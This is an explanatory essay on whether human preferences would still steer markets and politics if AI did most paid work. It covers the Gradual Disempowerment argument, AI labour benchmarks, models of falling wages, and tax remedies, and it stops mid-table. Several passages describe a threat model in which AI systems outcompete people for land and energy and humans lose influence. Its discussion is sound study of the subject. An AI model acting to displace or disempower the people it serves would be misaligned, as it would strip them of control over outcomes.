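# Will human preferences still shape economies and politics when AI can do most valued work?

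## What it means for preferences to shape an outcome

In most countries, people's preferences have some effect on what firms make and what governments do. Shoppers spend money, shareholders appoint directors, voters remove ministers, and workers can quit. Economists and political scientists have long studied these influences one at a time. More recently, AI researchers have asked what would remain of all of them if machines could do most of the work people are now paid to do.

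*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of buying a coffee. A person in a rich city can do this reliably because of the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, nearly all of them strangers to her and most of them working for their own benefit. This supply chain serves her because she has money, and she has money mainly because she does work that somebody will pay for. The paper reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and that pay for work has made up around 60 percent for over a century. It grants that this picture leaves out monopolies, externalities and many other problems in real coffee supply chains.

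So the buyer gets her coffee both because she asks for it and because other people need her work. If a machine did her job for less, asking would get her coffee only while she had money from another source.

### Preferences and constraints

A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes. Choices reveal preferences, and people also state them in words, for instance to a pollster. The two often disagree, and neither is a clean measurement. Someone who always buys the cheapest coffee may prefer the organic kind and be short of money, so her purchases reveal a ranking only among things she can afford. Someone who tells a pollster that she would pay extra gives up nothing by saying so. (Where preferences come from is a further difficulty, since habit, advertising and other people all help to form them.)

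Whether a preference has any effect depends on what limits the decision-maker. A constraint is binding if relaxing or altering it would lead the decision-maker to do something else. Suppose a coffee roaster earns $4 on each kilogram. Her machine roasts 10 kg an hour, and she can run it for 50 hours a week. Customers would buy 600 kg a week at a price fixed by contract, but she can roast only 500. One more hour of machine time would let her roast another 10 kg and earn another $40. Economists call the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price, which here is $40 for an hour of machine time.

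Now suppose she buys a second machine and has 100 hours of machine time a week. Roasting the 600 kg her customers want takes 60 hours. Another hour would earn her nothing because nobody would buy the extra coffee, so the constraint on machine time is slack and its shadow price is zero. Demand is now the binding constraint. If customers wanted one more kilogram, she would earn another $4.

The customers wanted the same amount throughout. Before the second machine arrived, she would have roasted 500 kg whether they wanted 550 kg or 650 kg. (Without the fixed price, eager customers would have bid the price up and kept some influence that way.) After the machine arrived, she roasted exactly as much as they wanted. A strong, sincere preference can change nothing at the margin, and it can gain or lose its effect because something else changes.

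The worry about AI has the same form, with human work in place of machine time. An employer who needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, so their consent is a binding constraint. Suppose a machine can then do the same job for $3 an hour, and customers do not care who does it. An hour of human work is now worth at most $3 to the employer. If people will not work for so little, the employer loses nothing when they refuse, so the shadow price of their consent is zero, even if their views about pay, hours and safety have not changed.

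### Satisfaction, dependence and enforcement

The statement that human preferences shape the world can mean at least three things. It can mean that people get what they want (satisfaction), that different preferences would have produced different outcomes (dependence), or that people could get their way by insisting, even if whoever is in charge wished otherwise (enforcement). These claims are easy to confuse because all three more or less hold in a coffee shop. The customer gets her coffee, she would have got tea if she had wanted tea, and she could go next door if the shop turned her away.

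A well-kept dog, by contrast, has most of what it wants. Its preferences affect what happens because its owner pays attention and buys another food when it leaves one. But they have this effect only because she is fond of the dog. If she tires of it, or moves to a flat where the landlord forbids animals, the dog can do very little about it.

With a benevolent dictator it matters how the benevolence works. One dictator might commission polls every month and do what they recommend. Another might never ask, and simply happen to share the public's tastes. Their subjects could be equally content. Yet a change of mind among the public would alter policy only under the dictator who polls, and the public could force a change on neither of them. (This supposes a dictator who can manage without the public's taxes and soldiers. Real ones cannot, or could not until now.)

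A lucky coincidence can satisfy people's preferences without those preferences shaping the outcome. For example, a company might dig a reservoir to cool its data centre, and the people nearby might turn out to love swimming in it. The company would have dug the reservoir even if they had wanted a meadow.

Preferences can also shape an outcome without being satisfied. If a spiteful ruler finds out what the public wants and does the opposite, policy depends completely on public preferences. Two parties who can each block the other may end up in a stalemate that neither wanted, although both have real power.

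People's ability to enforce their preferences seems to matter, even when those preferences are already satisfied. Satisfaction that depends on goodwill or luck lasts only as long as they do, and it is hard to see who could vouch for the goodwill of every future owner, government or machine. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might reply that a person with a good and permanent guardian has lost nothing. But people commonly want to run their own lives, and a guardian who met every other wish would leave that one unmet. The first argument, that goodwill or luck may run out, needs fewer assumptions and seems sufficient by itself.

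*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses both whether people get what they want and whether they influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment in a footnote as the degree to which a system, whether a machine or a whole society, satisfies what humans want. Their six-step argument concludes that people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. A society that kept people like well-kept pets would be well aligned under the footnote's definition, even though its people had lost the influence that the conclusion is about. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the far end of the process to farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", and they count the loss of influence as enormous even if living standards hold up. But they also expect satisfaction to fall, because they think people's influence and the need for their work have kept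 it up so far. That claim about how economies and states have behaved could be true of some forms of influence and false of others.

### The channels

Preferences can act on outcomes in at least six ways.

| Channel | How preferences act through it | What gives it force | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Buyers pay for some things and not for others | Buyers have money that sellers want | Explicit |
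| Ownership | Owners appoint managers, and keep or sell land and shares | Courts and police uphold property | Explicit |
| Work and its refusal | People take jobs, leave them or strike | Employers cannot cheaply replace them | Both |
| Votes | Voters choose and remove governments | Officials and soldiers act on the result | Explicit |
| Revolt | Subjects, officials or soldiers stop obeying | Rulers cannot govern without them | Both |
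| Delegation | A person instructs an agent, human or machine | The agent is competent and loyal | Explicit |

An explicit channel is a deliberate act by which people steer a system, such as a vote, a purchase or a boycott. Implicit dependence is a system's need for human work, taxes or obedience, which gives it a reason to serve people even when no one tells it to. For example, a city short of nurses has a reason to help them find housing, whether or not they vote. Strikes and revolts belong in both categories because they are deliberate acts that have force only where this dependence exists.

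Several of the other channels also rely on implicit dependence. An election result has no effect unless officials act on it, and the value of a share certificate depends on what a court will enforce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people underrate implicit dependence because nobody has seen a society without it. This seems right, though it also means we have no direct evidence of what such a society would be like.

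People's preferences can lose influence through one channel, such as work, while keeping it through another, such as spending. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* includes a story about the head of a hammer company who does not want to dismiss his workers, having known their families for years. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it, so he must replace his staff or go out of business. The customers' preferences determine this outcome, and his and his workers' preferences have no effect on it. Consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers' choices, weighted by the money they spend, determine what firms produce, holds in this story. But the dismissed workers are also customers of other firms, and they have less influence as buyers once they lose their wages.

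The harm from a channel's failure would depend on how much else people keep, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Suppose people command 90 of an economy's 100 units of resources, and a generation later command 180 out of 2,000. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 9 percent. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much control over resources that they cannot meet even their basic needs.

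Having a smaller share of resources may not matter much for goods that become cheap as the economy grows. But the supply of some things, such as land, hardly grows at all. If everyone bids for land in proportion to their resources, people with 9 percent of the resources end up with about 9 percent of the land, however many films and medicines they can afford. This is one way relative disempowerment could become absolute. The authors write that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that firms might stop maintaining supply chains for human customers once those customers are a small part of the market. None of this is inevitable. For instance, a law that reserved land for people would prevent some of it, if the law were enforced.

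### How far off the premise is

All of this assumes highly capable AI, meaning AI that, with robots where needed, performs most valued tasks at least as well as people and at lower cost. Such AI does not exist as of late 2026, but the gap has narrowed quickly on some measures.

The most direct of these is probably the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs with the data company Scale AI. It has 240 real commissions from the freelancing platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, which took the freelancers an average of 29 hours each. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 15.8 percent in July 2026. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2,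 from the AI company Anthropic, scored 41.3 percent and the next best model 21.3 percent, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

The index's reliance on human judges counts in its favour. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed nearly three times as much of one new model's work as people did (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). But the index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that run for months. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply the full automation of a profession.

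The savings from using AI are also uncertain. The median commission paid about $200, and in the July round the Center allowed up to $150 of computing per project for its best model. The $150 is a limit, not an average, but it suggests that the savings on smaller jobs may be slight.

Other tests give less dramatic results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Yet Anthropic's announcement of one of these models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such uneven ability is hard to put on one scale. The evaluation group METR tries to in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a model's time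 horizon as the length of task, in human experts' time, that it can complete with a given reliability. METR calculates this from software tasks. The measure does not carry over to the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human working time rose.

There is less evidence about robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Sorting parts is one narrow job, and one failure in 25 is probably too many for an assembly line that has to run unattended.

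Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, examined whether AI agents affected hiring at US public firms. He treated a firm as more exposed to agents if its share price moved with the weekly amount of work agents did. At firms one standard deviation more exposed, growth in job postings was 2.11 percent lower after six months and 3.20 percent lower after nine, with the decline concentrated in non-senior jobs. The exposure measure is indirect, since it reflects what investors seem to believe, and job postings are an imperfect measure of employment. Still, the results are some evidence that employers' need for junior staff has begun to weaken where agents are useful.

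The best survey of economists on whether and when AI will be able to do most valued work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public, which of three scenarios would best match AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home in the world. A capability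 counts only if the computing costs no more than a human professional's pay and the result is as reliable as the professional's work.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The accurate forecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

The 14 percent is not quite a probability for the premise. The scenario has a date, which the premise lacks, and its AI costs no more than people, whereas the premise is about AI that costs less. The scenario also describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The sample is small, although the authors reweighted it to match the economists they had invited. The fieldwork ended when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5 percent, so some respondents might answer differently now.

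The economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario are perhaps more surprising than the 14 percent. Their median forecast for 2050 in that scenario had the economy growing by 3.5 percent a year and labour force participation at 55 percent, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. They put the labour share, the fraction of income paid for human work, at 45 percent, down from 55.5 percent in 2025 on the survey's measure, which covers US business outside farming. The AI experts' median for the labour share was 40 percent. These are large changes, but wages would remain a major source of income, and people would still have considerable economic leverage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth: earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, human labour remains a bottleneck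 in some sectors, and chips, power plants and data centres take years to build. Those reasons bear mostly on how fast capable AI spreads, and less on what happens once it has spread and is cheaper than people at most things.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from beliefs about when such AI would arrive. This is a good reason to treat the premise as a condition. People who give it a 5 percent or a 90 percent chance can still ask what would happen to people's influence if it held, and much of the dispute seems to be about that question. The condition can also hold in part. The roaster's first machine stopped being a bottleneck while the rest of her business stayed the same, and human work could likewise stop being a bottleneck in one occupation after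 another, well before AI does most of what people now do for pay.

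## Who directs production when wages shrink

The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the idea of consumer sovereignty in his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. He called consumers sovereign when, as citizens, they have not handed over to political institutions "for authoritarian use" the power they have through demanding or refusing goods. Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* that Hutt saw this as an ideal for judging economies. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt was less interested in efficiency or welfare than in who holds power in a free society.

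Economists had compared markets to elections before Hutt. Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that the market "is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". But in such a democracy someone who spends $100,000 a year has ten times the votes of someone who spends $10,000. Hutt thought that each person's preferences ought to have equal influence on production, and he knew that the rich could back theirs with more money. He expected the number of poor people to make up for this. The goods they buy often become cheaper to make as more people buy them, so he thought the market would serve their tastes, sometimes better than it served the tastes of the rich. In a letter of 1932 he compared the market's impartiality to that of the ballot box, and set aside "the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". (Decades later, Desmarais-Tremblay notes, he proposed weighting real votes in South Africa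 by income or taxes paid, to counter the effect of enfranchising Black citizens.)

The complication would be much larger if work paid little, because Hutt's point about cheap mass-market goods holds only while most people have money to buy them.

### Capital that needs workers and capital that replaces them

In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel write that the share of income going to owners of capital in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. The usual explanation is that capital and labour complement each other. A worker gets little use out of a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable.

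Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. As capital per worker grows, the labour share of income rises if the elasticity is below one and falls if it is above one. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of income and capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, wages quadruple relative to the return on capital, and the labour share rises to 75 percent. If it is 2, relative wages rise by only about 41 percent, and the labour share falls to about 51 percent.

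Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. This is good evidence about the past, but it comes from machines that needed people to run them. A robot that does a whole job and can also repair other robots is more like an additional worker than another tool for existing workers.

### The ceiling on wages

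Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this could lead. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He does not assume that computing is free. Each kind of work has its own price in computing, which he calls α. If people put L hours into some kind of work, and firms also devote Q units of computing to it, the total amount of that work is

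X = L + Q/α.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so either the amount of this work or its value must grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without that work becoming extremely expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

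In his model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. If one such task still required people, it would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until firms found it worth using computing power to do it. People may keep doing some supplementary work by themselves, but only where their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

The value of the computing needed to do a worker's job puts a ceiling on the worker's wage. Suppose a unit of computing produces $2 of output in its best use, and an hour of an accountant's work takes 15 units. No firm will then pay the accountant more than $30 an hour. More chips will not raise the ceiling, because the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant level in the long run. But output grows with the supply of computing, so wages shrink as a fraction of output.

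Restrepo also derives an upper limit on the labour share of H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to do everything people can do and Q is all the computing power in the economy. The labour share can be at most half when Q equals H, and at most 5 percent when Q is 19 times H.

His figures give a very rough estimate of how far away this is. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. At the low figure for the brain, 8 billion people come to about 8 × 10^25, so computing power would have to grow about 1.5 million times before the formula forced the labour share down to 5 percent. The last thousandfold increase took about 16 years, and at that pace this one would take about 33. But software may do a job with far less computing than the brain of the person it replaces, as a pocket calculator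 does with long division, and the ceiling would then be lower and take effect sooner.

Labour's share of income can fall without pay falling. In Restrepo's model, total wages never drop below their level before AI. Any group of workers could in principle withdraw, trade only with one another, and produce what they produced before, so a competitive market must pay them at least what they would earn that way. This guarantee covers workers as a whole, so particular occupations can still suffer sudden losses. It also requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers who withdraw need land or energy that data centres are bidding for, they may not be able to produce as much as before. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. Tenants may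 not benefit from that rise, because much of it could go to landowners.

### Comparative advantage

People who expect human work to keep its value often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI system can draft 12 contracts or answer 12 calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer six calls. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole contract for each call it answers, while the person gives up only a sixth of one. If there is a single AI system and a contract is worth $10, the AI should draft contracts and leave the calls to the person. The six calls she answers in an hour save the AI half an hour, in which it can draft six more contracts, so her hour is worth $60.

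This depends on the AI's time being scarce. A busy lawyer cannot make a second copy of herself, but a firm can run a second copy of a program. Suppose another copy costs $2 an hour in chips and electricity. The firm no longer gives up any contracts when the AI answers calls, since it can just start another copy, and six calls take that copy half an hour and cost $1. The person's comparative advantage still lies in answering calls, but her hour is now worth $1. (Competition would also bring the price of a contract down to about 17 cents, so the six extra contracts would be worth $1 too.)

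Comparative advantage therefore determines which job people should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay well. Restrepo makes a similar point from trade theory. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. Computers could come to play the large country's role within an economy.

Whether people could live on such a wage depends on how scarce chips remain. If demand from other uses raises the cost of running a copy to $200 an hour, the work of the person answering calls would be worth $100 an hour. If copies stay cheap, she would be in the position Paul Crowley describes in a comment that Zvi quotes in *Dos Capital*, where AI does everything he does, but better and for less than it costs him to eat.

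### An economy of a hundred people

In this example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. Ten of them own all the capital, and all 100 share the wages equally. A person directs a unit of output if she has the money to decide what it should be, whether she consumes or invests it. The table shows what happens when the labour share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, and then when the government takes 30 percent of capital income and pays it equally to everyone. Total output stays the same throughout.

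| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 5% | 5%, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 without capital | 54 | 4.5 | 30.2 |
| The 10 owners | 46 | 95.5 | 69.8 |
| All people | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row does not change. As long as people, rather than AI systems, own the capital, production still follows the preferences of human buyers and investors. But a falling labour share first changes whose preferences count. The 90 have lost more than nine-tenths of their influence over production, and the tax returns only about half of what they lost.

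Concentrated wealth would change what firms make. Trammell and Patel suggest that the extremely rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no use for ordinary family homes around Kansas City.

Holding output fixed simplifies the arithmetic but may overstate how poor the 90 become. If total wages do not fall, as in Restrepo's model, the labour share can drop from 60 to 5 percent only if output rises at least twelvefold, to 1,200 units. The 90 would still receive 54 units and could buy as much as before, but they would direct 4.5 percent of the economy.

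### Whether ownership would stay concentrated

People could make up for lost wages with income from capital if they owned enough of it. Trammell and Patel argue that most people do not, and that without redistribution the gap in ownership will keep growing. They take the idea from Thomas Piketty, who claimed in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to rise because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when more capital meant higher wages and lower returns, but expect him to be right once machines can replace workers.

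Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the next 9 percent own 39 percent, so the assumption that 10 people in 100 own everything is close to true for shares. The poorer half own 1 percent of shares, and about half of their wealth is in housing, which does not help produce or run robots.

Differences in saving and returns then compound. If one family's fortune grows by 6 percent a year and another's by 4, the ratio of the first to the second doubles about every 36 years. Large investors can also buy into private firms while they are growing fastest. Private firms held 19 percent of US corporate capital at the time of the essay, up from 8 percent in 2000.

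Several forces that now disrupt this pattern would weaken. Young people could no longer save much from their wages, and poor countries could no longer catch up by employing underused workers with imported machines. New fortunes now often go to founders who started with little, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody already owned. A family that spent its inheritance would have no way to earn it back.

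Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They also want heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. They think the capital tax must be global because robot factories can be built anywhere without a local workforce. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax increase in one by sending all her new investment to the other. At a 5 percent return, she would need about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but at a 100 percent return she would need only a year. With returns that high, a tax haven might even outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

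### Objections to the forecast and the tax

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could make workers easier to replace and that capital's share of income could then rise substantially, but he doubts it would approach 100 percent. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to accumulate without limit. Each additional machine would always have to earn enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's equipment becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines must earn more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist. At some point they may not, and capital's share might then settle at, say, 70 or 80 percent.

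This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but it is less reassuring for the 90. If capital's share is 70 percent, they direct 27 units, half as many as before. If it is 80 percent, they direct 18.

His objection to the tax is more serious. Suppose savers insist on a certain return after tax and spend their savings if they cannot get it. A 30 percent tax on capital income then shrinks the capital stock until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. With fewer machines, workers produce less and their wages fall.

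This effect is larger when labour's share of output is smaller. With a labour share of 60 percent and an elasticity of one, output in the example would eventually fall from 100 to about 79, wages would fall from 60 to 47, and the tax would raise 9.5. The 90 would have about 51 units after the payout, compared with 54 without the tax. With a labour share of 5 percent, output would fall by more than 99 percent in the long run under the same formula. The 30 units in the table are therefore what the 90 would get before savers had time to respond.

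But these results assume that returns have already fallen to the lowest level savers will accept, and Trammell and Patel describe an economy where returns stay well above it. If capital earns 20 percent after depreciation and savers would settle for 3, a 30 percent tax still leaves them with 14. They would keep accumulating capital, though more slowly, and tax revenue would keep growing. Albrecht says that whatever makes capital accumulate explosively also makes taxing it ineffective, but that seems right only if growth eventually levels off. Nobody knows whether it will, and a high capital tax introduced while wages are still most people's main income could make them poorer. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today, because growth would then depend on saving.

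Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do everything, then everyone can have everything, and it matters little who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to assume that such powerful AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, yet people found new work that paid much better.

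The farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do, so we can learn little from their history about an economy where machines can do the new jobs as well. Thompson also thinks people will want some work done by humans because humans do it, which would be a different reason for jobs to survive. Property law might not last, but if it did not, the owners would be less secure too, and the 90 might not gain.

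The argument from abundance does not show that people will get what machines could produce. A robot may be able to build a house for anyone, but under current property law its owner has no reason to build one for someone who cannot pay. Zvi argues, against those who would leave everything to markets, that people with no capital and no income will starve even if prices fall and quality rises.

But he agrees with Thompson that inequality is not bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries that people with great wealth can turn it into political power. He also thinks Trammell and Patel too readily assume that people will still own the capital and that governments will still be able to tax it.

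### What each remedy would return

The remedies differ in how much spending power they would return to people without capital. The table applies each one to the 100-person economy with a labour share of 5 percent. It assumes that the government pays out the revenue equally, output stays at 100, and people consume 40 units, half of them AI services, and invest the other 60. It also assumes that natural resources earn 5 percent of all income, a share that Trammell and Patel give as a rough upper limit for today.

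| Remedy | Units raised | Units the 90 then direct | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 | Nobody |
| 30% tax on capital income | 28.5 | 30.2 | Residents of the taxing country |
| Public fund owning 30% of capital | 28.5 | 30.2 | Residents of the country with the fund |
| 30% tax on consumer spending | 12 | About 11 | Residents of the taxing country |
| 100% tax on natural-resource income | 5 | 9 | Residents of the country with the resources |
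| 10% token tax | 2 | About 6 | Residents of the country where people use the AI |

A public fund would return as much as the capital tax and let the public vote as a shareholder on what companies build. Restrepo suggests something similar, treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. The difficulty is that the state would first have to buy, build or take the capital. Giving shares directly to individuals would spread control more widely, but some people would sell them and spend the money. Trammell and Patel mention a legal limit on how fast people may spend their assets as one way to prevent this.

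The tax on consumer spending raises less because the owners invest most of their income. It also avoids much of Albrecht's objection, since people can't escape a constant tax on spending by spending sooner. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax would cause no inefficiency in a simple model of an automated economy, but they object that ownership would keep concentrating. So a consumption tax may be better for giving people money, while a capital tax or public fund may be better for giving them some control over investment.

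Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose the token tax in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The tax would be a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud provider that ran the model would check the token count. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so it would miss the AI that a firm uses to design cars or run a warehouse. In a largely automated economy, much of the value would probably come from such uses. To raise as much as the capital tax in the table, the token tax would need a rate of about 140 percent, even if people kept buying just as many tokens.

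The advantage of a token tax is that the revenue goes to the country where people use the AI. Most of the companies that own the best models are in the United States and China. If those two countries taxed capital and paid the proceeds to their own residents, a worker in Kenya who lost her job to an American model would get nothing. A token tax would at least let Kenya collect revenue on the AI services Kenyans bought.

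The size of a basic income depends on the tax that funds it. Giving the 90 back the 54 units they directed before would mean paying everyone 0.55 units, which would take a 58 percent tax on capital income. Zvi says that a very small tax would be enough to make everyone rich, and this is true if output has grown. With output at 1,200 and a labour share of 5 percent, a tax of just over 5 percent on capital income would double what the 90 can buy, from 54 units to 108. They would then direct 9 percent of the economy, compared with 54 percent before. That tax could satisfy someone who thinks inequality matters only when people are poor, but giving most people a real say in what the economy produces would take a much larger one. In either case, the payments would last only as long as the state was willing and able to make them.

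## Whether people will keep paying for human work

People without capital would need less help from the state if customers still wanted to buy their work. Some customers might want it even when a machine could do the job equally well. Parents go to a school concert to see their children play, even though they could find better performances of the same music. If enough spending depends on who does the work, human work could stay valuable even when machines can do it.

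### How spending could move towards people

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a detailed version of this argument. He defines the relational sector as goods and services that customers value partly because a human provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and craft work as well as the arts.

His argument starts with AI making standardised goods cheap, which raises people's real income because their money buys more. As people get richer, they spend most of the increase on goods with a high income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. A good with an elasticity above one takes a growing share of people's budgets as their income rises. For example, if incomes rose tenfold and the elasticity of restaurant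 meals stayed at 1.3, spending on restaurant meals would rise about twentyfold, and their share of spending would double. Imas thinks that many of the goods with a high elasticity are relational. Relational services also take a larger share of spending because human time stays scarce while machine-made goods get cheaper, which makes these services relatively expensive.

The historical evidence comes from a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri on how economies moved from agriculture to manufacturing and then to services. Imas reports their estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of this shift, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. So people changed what they bought mainly because they had become richer and wanted different things. He finds a similar pattern among households today. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3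 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

This is good evidence that richer people buy more services, but it doesn't show why. Until recently, people provided almost every service. A family that hires a tutor may want a person to take an interest in their child, or they may just want the child to learn algebra, and they pay the same either way. If a machine taught algebra better, only a family that wanted the personal interest would still pay for a human tutor.

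Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, neither of which requires a barista.

### What exclusivity adds

Imas has another reason to expect demand for human work to keep growing. He thinks people want some things because others want them and cannot have them, and that such desires are hard to satisfy because they depend on comparison.

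Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with real purchases. In one experiment they asked people how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some people at random from buying it, the others were willing to pay nearly 50 percent more. In an auction experiment, four bidders who had seen two others excluded bid nearly 60 percent more on average than six bidders with nobody excluded, although they faced less competition. The effect largely vanished when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did. In a later study with an art print, the median willingness to pay rose by 50 percent when 40 of 100 participants would lose the chance to buy. (Imas's essay describes the effect as a rough doubling, which is more than these figures support.)

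These experiments are about exclusion, which the owner of a machine can also create by printing only one copy. A newer experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether exclusion matters more for human work. People bid for art prints that the researchers described as made by a person or with AI. Imas told Patel in an interview that participants paid real money, and that the researchers told some of them there was one copy and others that there were 500. According to his essay, being the only copy rather than one of 500 added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints and 21 percent to the value of AI-made ones.

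Imas concludes that people see anything an AI made as reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies. That seems plausible, but AI-made prints still gained 21 percent from being exclusive, about half as much as human-made prints. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the interview that the number of copies made no difference to the AI prints. The result also concerns only prints, and patients may not care whether their nurse treats other people too.

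### How labour could take almost everything

Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Patel, shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could in theory keep the labour share high. Suppose people consume an amount K of machine-made goods and an amount L of human work, and their satisfaction is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

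Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1 more, so people could live quite happily without human work. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The gain per unit from slightly more machine-made goods (K) is 10e^−K, and from slightly more human work (L) it is e^−L. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these gains, because otherwise buyers would switch to whichever gave them more for their money. Multiplying each gain by the quantity therefore gives total spending on each kind of good, up to a common factor. The table shows this spending for L = 1.

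| Machine-made goods (K) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

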